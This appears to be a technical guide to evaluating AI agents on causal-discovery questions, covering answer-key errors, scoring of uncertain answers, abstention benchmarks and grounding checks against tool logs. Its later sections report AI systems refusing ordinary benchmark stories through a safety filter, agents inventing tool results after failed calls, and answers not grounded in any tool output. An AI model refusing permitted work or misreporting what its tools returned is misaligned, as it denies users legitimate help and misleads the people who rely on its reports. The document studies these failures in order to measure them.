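So the sample size has to be large enough to detect the minimum partial correlation. Deb and colleagues discard graphs with relevant partial correlations below 0.1, but their datasets have only 15 to 50 observations. With 50 observations, Fisher's z would detect a correlation of 0.1 about 11% of the time, and it would take about 780 to detect it 80% of the time. Many of the correlations in their graphs are probably much stronger than 0.1, but PC's skeletons still had an F1 of only 62.1%. With exact independences, the F1 would have been 100%. Larger graphs make the problem worse. *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* reports that PC did poorly even at finding the skeleton as the number of variables grew.

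If neither more data nor stronger effects are practical, the tester can supply exact independences. The tester can include them in the question, as in Corr2Cause, or have the independence tool compute its answers from the hidden graph by d-separation instead of testing the data. The data key is then exactly right, but the test no longer shows how the agent handles noise.

*CausalDS* separates the answer key from the noise in another way. Its questions are mostly about effects rather than structure, and software uses the causal graph to check whether the data could determine the effect. If not, the correct answer is to abstain. The agent sees only noisy measurements of some variables, which makes the effect harder to estimate but never changes whether the agent should abstain.

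### Ambiguous wording

In the bus example, the correct label for "A causes D" depends on whether "causes" includes indirect causes. If it means only "directly causes", the statement is S3, which is false. If it includes indirect causes, the statement is S4, which is true of the world and uncertain given the data. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) avoids the ambiguity by adding "The cause can be direct or indirect" to its question.

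Models can miss the distinction even when the question is worded clearly. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, giving the variables' names and descriptions but no data. The models said yes for 40.0% of the pairs with only an indirect link and 36.0% of those where the arrow ran the other way, compared with 28.2% of the remaining pairs without an arrow. They stated at least 80% confidence in about four out of five of their errors on the indirect pairs.

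*Causal Order* (2023) points out that even a perfect expert who sees only two variables cannot tell whether one causes the other directly, because that depends on which other variables are in the graph. A statement about direct causes should therefore always come with the full list of variables. Whether there is any causal path between the two does not depend on the other variables in the graph.

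One Corr2Cause template reads "A causes something else which causes D", and Jin and colleagues count this as true only if A is an indirect cause of D and *not* also a direct one. Suppose the bus graph had an extra arrow from A to D because frost also makes the engine hard to start. Frost would still cause ice, which delays the bus, so an ordinary reader would call the sentence true, but it would be false under Corr2Cause's definition.

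"Common cause" and "common effect" also need definitions. In Corr2Cause, a common cause must directly cause both variables, and a common effect must be a direct effect of both. Frost and roadworks therefore have no common effect, even though both delay the bus. Han and colleagues also count common causes that act through intermediate variables.

The instructions should give the agent the key's definition of "uncertain". Otherwise it may use the label for any answer it isn't sure of.

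### Extended Corr2Cause

A published answer key can contain answers that violate its own rules. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) mainly argues that common ways of training or prompting language models cannot reliably separate causal graphs whose descriptions are almost identical. In its alternative, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), the model proposes candidate graphs and then answers simple questions, such as whether D would change if someone set A. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph.

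To illustrate the problem, Roy and Parbhoo compare the chain V1 → V2 → V3 with the fork V1 ← V2 → V3. They write that the two graphs have identical descriptions but "require opposite labels", and that they are not Markov equivalent. But the graphs are equivalent by Verma and Pearl's criterion, because they have the same links and no colliders. A claim should also get the same label for both graphs. Roy and Parbhoo's rule labels a claim positive only if it holds in every graph that fits the description, and identical descriptions fit the same graphs. "V1 causes V3" holds in the chain but not in the fork, so its label is negative whichever graph generated the description. Elsewhere in the paper, a figure caption calls the chain and the fork "observationally equivalent", and an appendix says that observation can't distinguish them.

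The mistake doesn't refute their theorem, which is a general bound on how differently a certain type of predictor can score two similar inputs. Graphs from different classes can also have very similar descriptions, and the introduction defines the problem in terms of such pairs. But the mistake does affect what A-CBO can achieve. Roy and Parbhoo argue that a reliable answer from the model carries the same logical content as a physical experiment. If the description fits both the chain and the fork, however, it doesn't determine whether setting V1 would change V3. The model's answer is then a guess, so it can't remove a graph from the list as salting the road can.

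Roy and Parbhoo also introduce Extended Corr2Cause, a benchmark with 18,000 test items on graphs of 7 to 24 variables. They state, and repeat in their table of experimental settings, that all of these items have negative labels. If so, an agent that always answers "no" scores 100%, which is higher than the accuracy of A-CBO with its best model (83.2% in one of the paper's tables and 86.0% in another).

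But their table of dataset statistics lists 16% positive labels for graphs with 7 variables, rising to 46% for those with 18 or more. If the test items have the same proportions, always answering "no" gives the scores in the second column:

| Variables | Always "no" (%) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa (%) | Preference-trained RoBERTa (%) | A-CBO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 78.5 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 91.4 |
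| 11–15 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 88.7 |
| 16–20 | 54.8 | 45.8 | 52.7 | 84.2 |
| 21–24 | 54.0 | 35.1 | 42.9 | 79.8 |
| All | 62.7 | 52.2 | 58.0 | 86.0 |

On this reading, A-CBO clearly beats the constant answer, but the two trained models that Roy and Parbhoo compare it with do not, at any size. The reported lead of 28 to 34 points is then mostly a lead over models that did worse than the constant answer. The paper also reports F1 scores for the benchmark, which make little sense without positive items, so the mixed labels may be the correct version, but the paper doesn't settle this. A-CBO's result on the original Corr2Cause, an F1 of 93.2 against 92.0 for a fine-tuned model, does not depend on the new labels.

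### Checking a key by program

For small graphs, a program can check the key by brute force. Four variables allow 543 causal graphs. The program works out which independences each graph implies and keeps the graphs whose independences match those of the bus graph. It should find exactly two. Six variables allow about 3.8 million graphs, which is still manageable. For larger graphs, *Efficient Enumeration of Markov Equivalent DAGs* (2023) gives an algorithm that starts from the CPDAG and lists the members of the class, in time per graph proportional to the number of variables plus links. The class can be enormous. If ten variables are all linked to each other, it has 10! = 3,628,800 members. Fang and colleagues' criterion labels direct-or-indirect causes without listing the members of the class. On small graphs, it also provides a second check on the key, because its labels should agree with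 those from the full list.

A program that removes duplicate graphs too early will produce wrong labels. A → B and B → A are the same graph up to renaming, but if only A → B stays on the list, "A directly causes B" will be labeled true. Jin and colleagues merge renamed graphs when they count them, but their published percentages suggest that the labels are sound. None of the 12 two-variable items is valid, and 3.33% of the 90 three-variable items are, which is three items. Three is correct because the only three-variable class with any settled arrows is the collider A → C ← B, which makes three claims valid: A directly causes C, B directly causes C, and A and B have a common effect.

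Other checks don't require a list of graphs. Renaming the variables should leave every label unchanged. If "B directly causes D" is true, "B is a direct or indirect cause of D" must also be true. Given exact independences, PC should return the CPDAG the key is based on. The tester should also calculate the score from giving the same answer to every question, which would have immediately exposed the problem with Extended Corr2Cause. On S1 to S6, always answering "true" scores four out of six under the hidden-graph key. Under the data key, always answering "true", "false" or "uncertain" scores two.

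Even when the labels are correct, a model may be able to predict them from the wrong features. A program computes the answers in CLadder, but in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) predicted 87% of them correctly from superficial features of the questions. They used a random forest, which is a simple statistical classifier. Many of the questions about average effects could be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question used "increase" or "decrease". When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. It is therefore worth testing any new set of items with a simple classifier trained on the wording alone.

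Complaints about a key need checking as well. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) wrongly claims that a CLadder question can't be answered from the information given. In the question, jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and no other causal relationships exist. Kwox has a probability of 3% with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka positively affects kwox through yupt, and CLadder's answer, "no", is correct. Yupt is the only route from jyka to kwox, so the effect through yupt is the whole effect, which is 3% minus 3%, or zero. The paper objects that the question gives no probabilities for yupt, but they aren't needed to calculate this effect.

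*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) suggests reviewing a label when at least four frontier models argue strongly for a claim that contradicts the key and the key's explanation contains evidence for that claim. The paper flagged three of 1,360 cases this way. It recommends using a panel of three annotators and a "contested" label where reasonable experts disagree. For statements about causal graphs, the reviewer can settle most disputes by listing the graphs. If the experts still disagree, the statement probably needs rewording.

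## Scoring sets of true, false and uncertain judgements

The bus question contains six statements, so a tester who has the key must still turn six comparisons into a score. There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree about which of two agents is better. Suppose an agent gives these answers:

| Statement | Data key | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| S1. A directly causes B | uncertain | uncertain |
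| S2. B directly causes D | true | true |
| S3. A directly causes D | false | false |
| S4. A is a direct or indirect cause of D | uncertain | true |
| S5. B and C both directly cause D | true | false |
| S6. C is a direct or indirect cause of A | false | false |

The agent makes two mistakes. On S4 it claims more than the data support, and on S5 it denies something the data establish.

### Four scores for one set of answers

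Accuracy per statement is the share of labels that match the key, here 4/6 or 0.67. It is easy to explain, but it treats all mistakes alike. It also counts some facts twice. S1 and S4 both depend on the direction of the line between A and B, so an agent that misreads it will probably get both wrong.

All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 if every label matches and 0 otherwise, so this agent gets 0. Random guessing gets all six labels right with probability (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729. But this scoring can make good agents look weak. An agent that labels each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). That falls to 35% with ten statements and 12% with twenty, so all-or-nothing scores are comparable only between questions with the same number of statements.

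Errors tend to cluster, as with S1 and S4, so the 90% agent passes more than 53% of the questions. If its judgements within each question were always all right or all wrong, it would pass 90%. All-or-nothing scoring makes most sense when the user needs the whole structure, for example to plan an intervention that one wrong arrow would spoil.

Macro-F1 extends the F1 score used for Corr2Cause to several labels. The grader computes F1 for each label separately and takes the average. A table of key labels against agent labels, called a confusion matrix, contains everything needed:

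| Key | Agent: true | Agent: false | Agent: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 (S2) | 1 (S5) | 0 |
| false | 0 | 2 (S3, S6) | 0 |
| uncertain | 1 (S4) | 0 | 1 (S1) |

- **True:** one of the agent's two "true" answers is right (precision 1/2), and it finds one of the two true statements (recall 1/2). F1 is 0.5.
- **False:** precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. F1 is 0.8.
- **Uncertain:** precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. F1 is 0.67.

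The average is 0.66. Every label has the same weight however rare it is, so an agent can't make up for failing on a few "uncertain" statements by getting many easy "false" ones right. It's best to add up the confusion matrices of all questions before computing macro-F1, because a single question may have no uncertain statements. If the agent also never answers "uncertain" on it, the F1 for that label is 0/0.

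Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader calculates chance agreement by multiplying each label's share of the key by its share of the agent's answers and adding the products. Here the sum is (2/6 × 2/6) + (2/6 × 3/6) + (2/6 × 1/6) = 1/3, so kappa is (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5. A perfect agent scores 1, and an agent whose answers are unrelated to the key scores about 0.

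For this answer key, kappa gives no information beyond accuracy. Each label is correct for exactly a third of the statements, so chance agreement is 1/3 whatever the agent answers. Kappa is useful when the labels are unbalanced. Always answering "invalid" on Corr2Cause gives an accuracy of 84.77% but a kappa of 0.

### Partial credit and penalties

None of these scores reflects how bad a mistake is. A second, more cautious agent might label S2 and S5 "uncertain" and get the other four statements right. It would have the same accuracy and kappa as the first agent, but it would make no false claims about what causes what, so someone who acts on the answers may well prefer it.

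One remedy is to give partial credit, such as half a point when either the key's label or the agent's, but not both, is "uncertain". Another is to penalise wrong definite answers. A simple version gives +1 for a match, −1 for a wrong "true" or "false", and 0 for "uncertain" where the key is definite. The first agent then scores 4 − 2 = 2 out of 6.

| Score | First agent | Cautious agent | Always "uncertain" |
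|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Partial credit | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Macro-F1 ranks the first agent higher, while partial credit and the penalty rank the cautious one higher. The last column shows a problem with the penalty, which gives a program that always answers "uncertain", without looking at the data, the same score as an agent that got two thirds of the statements right. Partial credit separates the two only slightly.

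Penalties for wrong answers are meant to discourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" can never score better than the best available guess. Developers who optimise their models for such tests therefore reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

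How large should the penalty be? Suppose a wrong definite answer costs λ points, and the agent knows that the key is definite, so "uncertain" is worth 0. If the agent's best definite answer is right with probability p, it earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

A definite answer has an expected score above 0 when p > λ/(1 + λ), where p is the agent's confidence in the answer and λ is the penalty for a wrong one. The agent therefore needs to be more than 50% confident with a penalty of 1, more than 75% with a penalty of 3, and more than 90% with a penalty of 9.

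Kalai and colleagues use the same relation in reverse. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t, sets the penalty to t/(1 − t), and states both in the question. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Without a stated threshold, the question doesn't specify how cautious a model should be, so two models with the same knowledge may get different scores because one is more cautious.

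However, the calculation doesn't apply directly to causal-structure questions, where "uncertain" can be the right answer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the key for S2 is "true" and a 40% chance that it is "uncertain". With a penalty of 1, "true" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and "uncertain" scores 0.4. The agent should therefore answer "uncertain", although it considers "true" more likely. When these are the only two possible labels, "true" has the higher average score only if its probability is above (1 + λ)/(2 + λ), which is 67% for a penalty of 1.

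The size of the penalty can also change which agent ranks higher. The first agent's score is (4 − 2λ)/6, so it beats always answering "uncertain" when the penalty is 0.9 but loses when it is 1.1. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. A penalised score also depends on both knowing the answer and judging one's own confidence, so a low score doesn't show which ability the agent lacks.

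The tester can measure confidence separately by asking the agent to state it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to give a numerical confidence with each answer, and they supplement the usual reward for correctness with a Brier score. For a single answer, this score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the first agent was 90% confident in its wrong answer to S4, its Brier score is 0.81. At 60% it would be 0.36. The agent does best on average by stating its real confidence, and no one has to choose a penalty. But an agent that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0% gets a perfect Brier score, so the tester also needs to measure accuracy.

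### "Uncertain", "declined" and no valid answer

Much of the trouble with penalties comes from using "uncertain" both for a claim about the evidence and for an agent's decision not to answer. An agent may decline because it has run out of time or failed to understand the tool output. The data settle S2 even if the agent can't work it out. If "uncertain" is the only way to avoid a definite answer, the grader can't tell whether an agent that uses it for S1 has understood the graph or given up.

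A better scheme therefore lets the agent choose between "true", "false", "uncertain" and "declined". The penalty then applies to every wrong label, including a wrong "uncertain", and "declined" scores 0. This restores the simple threshold, so an agent should give its most likely label if its confidence in it exceeds λ/(1 + λ), and otherwise decline. With a penalty of 1, the first agent still scores 2/6, but always answering "uncertain" now scores −2/6 and always declining scores 0. The cautious agent drops to 2/6 because it wrongly said that the data leave S2 and S5 open. With a penalty of 1/2, random guessing between the three labels averages exactly 0.

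The grader needs two more categories that the agent cannot choose. "No valid answer" covers missing and malformed answers, and "blocked" covers cases where the model provider's safety system stopped the response. Neither should earn a point, even if the correct answer is "uncertain". These statements should still count in the denominator of the main score, because an agent could otherwise raise its average by crashing on the hard ones. The number in each category should be reported next to the score, since formatting problems and reasoning problems need different fixes.

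Fixed labels also let a program grade answers by comparing two labels. Testers often have another language model grade free-text answers, and that model may reject a correct answer because it expresses doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their neutral wording but only 47.8% with the added doubt. The larger Llama-3-70B dropped only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges showed no such bias. These models are old, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

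### When the list of options produces the doubt

Even a clearly separate "Unknown" label can distort the answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions whose premises settle whether a conclusion is true or false. Each model answered the questions once with the options "True" and "False", and once with "Unknown" added.

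Adding an "Unknown" option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on the harder of the two question sets. On multiple-choice questions with four ordinary options, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Several follow-up tests looked for the cause:

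- The word itself hardly mattered. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the meaningless word almost as often, with a difference of at most 6.2 points. One model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.
- Chance was not the explanation either. In three repeats, the models gave "Unknown" all three times for 66.1% of the questions on which they had abstained before.
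- When the models had to answer these same questions without the extra option, they got 66.1% right (the two figures agree by coincidence). Guessing would give 50%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, the share it knows is 2 × 0.661 − 1, or about a third.
- Asked why they had abstained, the models blamed the question in at least 94.6% of cases and said that it had no definite answer.

Ling and colleagues conclude that models partly imitate abstention instead of expressing real doubt. Some of the drop may have another explanation. When "Unknown" is removed, a model can infer that the premises settle the question, so if it fails to prove a conclusion, it can infer that the conclusion is false. It can't infer this when "Unknown" is an option. The result with random words is only partial evidence against this explanation, because the models seem to have guessed what the odd third option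 was for. The models' own explanations fit both accounts. In either case, a model that couldn't find a proof reported that none existed, which confuses "I can't tell" with "the evidence doesn't settle it".

"Unknown" was still an informative answer, because the models chose it for 85.1% of the questions where it was correct and 34.5% of those where it wasn't. But if a causal-structure test had the same rates and a third of its statements were uncertain, only 55% of the "uncertain" answers would be right. The problem may be smaller for the best current models. In tests with Google's Gemma family, instruction tuning made the small models abstain more, but this effect largely disappeared in the versions with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

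A tester can check for the effect by running the statements whose correct answer is true or false both with and without the "uncertain" option, though removing that option gives the agent the same hint as in the logic questions. More directly, the tester can require the agent to support each "uncertain" answer with two graphs that fit the evidence, one in which the statement holds and one in which it fails. For S4, these are the two members of the equivalence class. A program can verify the graphs, and an agent that has given up will rarely be able to produce both.

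### CausalDS

*CausalDS* is the most thorough test so far of whether agents know when to abstain. Each task comes with a story that describes a causal graph, and about half the tasks in one exam and most in the other also require a data table. Most of the questions are about effects, and the agent should abstain if the effect is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited observational data could not determine it.

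In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and the soil's permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both. Statisticians call the subsidy an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation. With further assumptions, an instrument can reveal the effect of irrigation on fields where the subsidy changes the farmer's decision, but not the average effect over all fields, so that average is not identifiable. Most of the twelve models treated it as identifiable. Kimi K2.6 worked out the correct argument but gave the wrong answer because it guessed that the question came from a course, writing that "the problem might not be that nuanced".

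The scoring has to combine numerical answers with abstentions. *CausalDS* does so with a routing rule that sends each answer to one of two pools:

| | Agent gives an answer | Agent abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Effect is identifiable | graded on its content | 0 |
| Effect is not identifiable | 0 | 1 |

The three cells scored 0 or 1 count towards the pass rate, as do other questions with a right or wrong answer. An estimate of an identifiable effect goes into a separate measure of numerical error. Keeping the two measures separate avoids having to decide how many units of error a wrong abstention is worth.

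Under this rule, when a model wrongly abstains on a numerical question, the question counts as a failure in the pass-rate pool and is left out of the numerical errors. A model can therefore improve its error figures by skipping difficult estimates, although this lowers its pass rate. The pass rate also has a different denominator for different models. On the harder exam, 97 tasks belong in the pool whatever the model does, but GPT-5.5's pool grew to between 108 and 113. *CausalDS* therefore also reports how many tasks in the fixed pool each model passed in at least one of its three runs, and how many it passed in all three.

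The benchmark has two exams. The "realistic" exam has 100 tasks, whose mix of topics and graphs imitates published research, and the "hard" exam has 200 tasks with much noisier data. The table shows pass rates for six of the twelve models. "Definite" tasks are those where the model gave an answer and should have, and "abstention" tasks are those where it abstained or should have.

| Model | Realistic: all (%) | Definite (%) | Abstention (%) | Hard: all (%) | Definite (%) | Abstention (%) |
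|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 90.4 | 77.9 | 99.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 65.2 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 88.9 | 72.5 | 69.0 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 | 96.3 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 87.7 | 48.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 82.5 | 52.1 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 | 88.5 | 29.1 | 47.4 | 69.5 | 35.2 |

GPT-6 Astra's 96.1% on the realistic exam is the average of three runs on 34 tasks, so a single task is worth about three points. Its lead comes almost entirely from abstaining when no definite answer was possible. Claude Opus 4.8 got every definite task right but answered many of the tasks where it should have abstained. A current model can clearly recognize when to abstain, but most of the others don't do so reliably.

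Models with similar pass rates can also fail in opposite ways. In the abstention pool of the hard exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered when it should have abstained in 48.3% of cases and wrongly abstained in 3.4%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 10.5% and 16.8%. Across all models, unjustified answers were about three times as common as unjustified abstentions and mostly involved instruments, as in the irrigation story. The unjustified abstentions occurred mainly in graphs where an unmeasured common cause seems to make the effect impossible to calculate, but an intermediate variable makes it possible. The confusion matrix shows these differences, which are lost if a tester reports only the pass rate.

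A single combined score can hide even more. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate on both exams, but on the hard exam it came only fourth in the overall ranking, which also counts numerical errors. Its estimates were mostly good, but the ranges it gave were too narrow.

### How refusals changed one model's score

Claude Fable 5.1 came second overall on the hard exam but fifth on the realistic one, partly because its provider's safety system refused to process some of the realistic exam's stories. *CausalDS* counts a missing answer as a failure in the pass rate, and Fable's 82.5% on definite tasks in the realistic exam was the lowest of all twelve models. Its score on definite tasks in the hard exam was the second highest.

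The hard exam had no such problem because its creators had shown Fable each of the 686 candidate stories once beforehand and excluded the 67 that triggered a refusal. This makes the comparison of reasoning fairer, but people who use Fable for real work will still run into refusals. The exclusions also change the exam for every other model. It may be better to keep the stories and report two scores, one for all tasks and one for the tasks that no provider blocked.

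Refusals matter most when a test is otherwise easy. The realistic exam includes 17 tasks in which the model must draw the graph a story describes. Across the twelve models, 606 of 612 attempts were perfect, and three of the six failures were refusals by Fable on a single story.

Even *CausalDS* doesn't fully separate the kinds of non-answer. A missing answer file is a failure, but an empty answer field counts as an abstention, just like "unknown" or "n/a". An agent that accidentally leaves the field blank can therefore get credit for recognising that an effect is not identifiable. Fable gave no usable answer to one prediction task in all three of its runs, and the log records this as a repeated format error. Separate labels would make such cases easier to interpret.

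### Scoring a submitted graph

Instead of labeling statements, an agent may submit a graph, which is a compact set of judgements about pairs of variables. An arrow from X to Y means the agent judges "X directly causes Y" to be true, a plain line between them means "uncertain", and anything else means "false". The four variables of the bus example give 12 such statements, one for each direction of each pair.

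Accuracy is a poor measure here because most pairs of variables in a typical graph have no direct link. Under the data key, 8 of the 12 statements are false, so an agent that submits no links scores 8/12. The wrong graph that PC produced from 100 observations, A → B ← D ← C, also scores 8/12, although it has the right links and one correct arrow.

Graders therefore usually ignore the pairs that both graphs leave unlinked. Deb and colleagues compare the submitted arrows with those in the hidden graph:

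- directed precision = correct arrows / submitted arrows
- directed recall = correct arrows / true arrows
- directed F1 = 2 × correct arrows / (submitted arrows + true arrows)

They also report the *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), which counts the corrections needed to turn the submitted graph into the true one. An extra link, a missing link, a reversed arrow and an unresolved direction (a plain line where the true graph has an arrow) each count as one error. A grader who treats a reversal as a deletion plus an addition would count two errors, so any report of an SHD should state which convention it uses.

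Here are five possible submissions, scored against the true graph A → B → D ← C:

| Submitted graph | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → D ← C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A — B → D ← C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 (unresolved) |
| A → B ← D ← C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 (reversed) |
| Arrows between all pairs, in the order A, C, B, D | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 (extra) |
| No links | undefined | 0 | 0 | 3 (missing) |

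The second graph is the best possible answer from observational data, but SHD gives it the same score as the third, in which late buses cause ice. F1 separates these two, but it gives 0.67 to both the graph with one reversed arrow and the graph with three invented links. SHD gives the same score to the graph with three invented links and the graph with no links. If the agent has only observational data, scoring its graph against the CPDAG is better, and gives the second graph full marks.

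Precision and recall show whether an agent draws too many arrows or too few. In the part of Deb and colleagues' benchmark where agents can intervene, PC with a simple rule for choosing interventions had a precision of 66.9% and a recall of 32.8%. It drew few arrows, but most of them were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from the raw data, had a similar recall of 29.6% but a precision of only 35.0%. The F1 scores alone, 42.7% and 31.7%, don't show that the two differed mainly in precision.

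SHD favors cautious answers much more than F1 does. In the part without interventions, GPT-5.4 had a better F1 than PC (22.6% against 13.6%) but a worse SHD (9.40 errors per graph against 6.25). The true graphs averaged 6.8 arrows, so an agent that submitted no links would have had an average SHD of 6.8, better than GPT-5.4's. The two scores can differ this much because directed precision and recall ignore plain lines, while SHD counts each one as an error, either as an extra link or as an unresolved direction.

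## Checking the final answer against the tool output

Scores like those in the previous section compare the agent's answers with a key and ignore its log. But an agent can give the same six answers after reading a faulty graph correctly or without looking at the graph at all. To tell these cases apart, the grader checks the answers against the tool output in five steps:

1. Keep the complete log of tool calls and raw outputs.
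2. Split the answer into statements.
3. For each statement, find the outputs that bear on it.
4. Derive the label that those outputs support.
5. Compare that label with the agent's, and record the answer as supported, contradicted or not covered.

An answer is *grounded* if it follows from the tool output, even if that output is wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that without a check for grounding, an agent that invents a tool result gets the same mark as one that reports a failed call when both final answers are wrong.

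### Keeping the log

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends saving each tool call's name, arguments, returned values and errors, along with the final answer and the label the grading program extracted from it. Retries should be kept separate from the attempts they follow.

The study's own records, which cover 2,957 runs on synthetic financial cases, show how saving less limits later checks. When an agent's decision changed between repeated runs of a case, the software rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool outputs empty, so Khatchadourian could not use those logs to measure whether answers followed from the evidence. The software also filled in a default label whenever it found no decision in an answer, and the log doesn't show where it did so. In a causal test with "uncertain" as the default, a reader of such a log couldn't tell a crashed run from one where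 the agent answered "uncertain".

For each output, the log should contain both the tool's internal result and the text the agent read. If PC returns a matrix of links, for example, a formatting program that swaps rows and columns when turning it into text would reverse every arrow. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines faults of this kind, which can mislead the verifier as well as the agent because both read the same text. Whether an answer is grounded depends on the text the agent read. Comparing that text with the internal result is a separate check on the tool.

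### Deriving the tool key

Suppose the agent runs PC on data from 200 mornings. The sample correlations are 0.4 between A and B, 0.4 between B and D, 0.16 between A and D, and only 0.13 between C and D. Fisher's z for C and D is 1.83, just below 1.96, so PC deletes the line between roadworks (C) and the late bus (D). It removes A–D only after holding B fixed, so it correctly concludes that B is not a collider. With C–D gone, however, nothing reveals that D is one. PC returns

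A — B — D, with C unconnected

Three causal graphs fit this output. The grader derives the tool key from them in the same way as the data key:

| Statement | A → B → D | A ← B → D | A ← B ← D | Tool key | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1. A directly causes B | holds | fails | fails | uncertain | uncertain | supported |
| S2. B directly causes D | holds | holds | fails | uncertain | true | contradicted |
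| S3. A directly causes D | fails | fails | fails | false | false | supported |
| S4. A is a direct or indirect cause of D | holds | fails | fails | uncertain | true | contradicted |
| S5. B and C both directly cause D | fails | fails | fails | false | false | supported |
| S6. C is a direct or indirect cause of A | fails | fails | fails | false | false | supported |

The agent gives the same answers as the first agent in the previous section. The output for S2 doesn't rule out that ice delays the bus, but it doesn't establish it either. Since the label "true" means that the evidence settles the matter, the output contradicts the label. A grader who judges the claim itself instead of the label needs another verdict for such cases, such as the "unknown" that *State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) uses alongside "supported" and "contradicted".

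"Not covered" applies when no tool output is relevant to the statement, for instance if the agent tested only A and C and then labeled S2. The grader should use this verdict even if the agent answered "uncertain", because otherwise an agent that never called a tool could answer "uncertain" throughout and count as fully grounded.

The agent scores 4/6 under all three keys, but for different reasons:

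| Labels | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | Agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | uncertain | true | false | true | false | false | |
| Hidden-graph key | true | true | false | true | true | false | S1, S5 |
| Data key | uncertain | true | false | uncertain | true | false | S4, S5 |
| Tool key | uncertain | uncertain | false | uncertain | false | false | S2, S4 |

Combining the data key with the tool key is more informative than any of the three scores:

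| | Grounded | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Right | S1, S3, S6 | S2 |
| Wrong | S5 | S4 |

S5 is wrong because PC missed a link, and the agent reported PC's graph accurately. More data would probably correct S5 but not S4, because even the correct CPDAG doesn't determine whether frost causes lateness. S2 is right, but the agent didn't get it from this output. It may have relied on common sense about ice and buses.

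### Right answers that the tools did not supply

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) includes a table of this kind for agents that had to locate a given function or class definition in a Python repository. An answer counted as grounded if every file path, name and number in it appeared in some tool output. Each model ran once with an ordinary prompt and once with a strict one that told it to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse.

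| Model | Prompt | Right, grounded (%) | Right, not grounded (%) | Wrong, grounded (%) | Wrong, not grounded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | ordinary | 3.4 | 7.5 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | strict | 4.1 | 3.8 | 50.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | ordinary | 0.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | strict | 0.3 | 59.4 | 3.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | ordinary | 0.0 | 48.8 | 1.6 | 49.7 |
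| Gemma-4-31B | strict | 3.4 | 44.7 | 9.7 | 42.2 |

With the ordinary prompt, the two larger models were right about half the time, but none of their right answers passed the grounding check. The models may have known popular repositories from training. Accuracy fell from 52% on the most popular repositories to 24% on the least popular, although Elkoussy and Perez note that popular repositories also differ in size and complexity. The check is also strict, since a single name that appears in no tool output makes the whole answer ungrounded.

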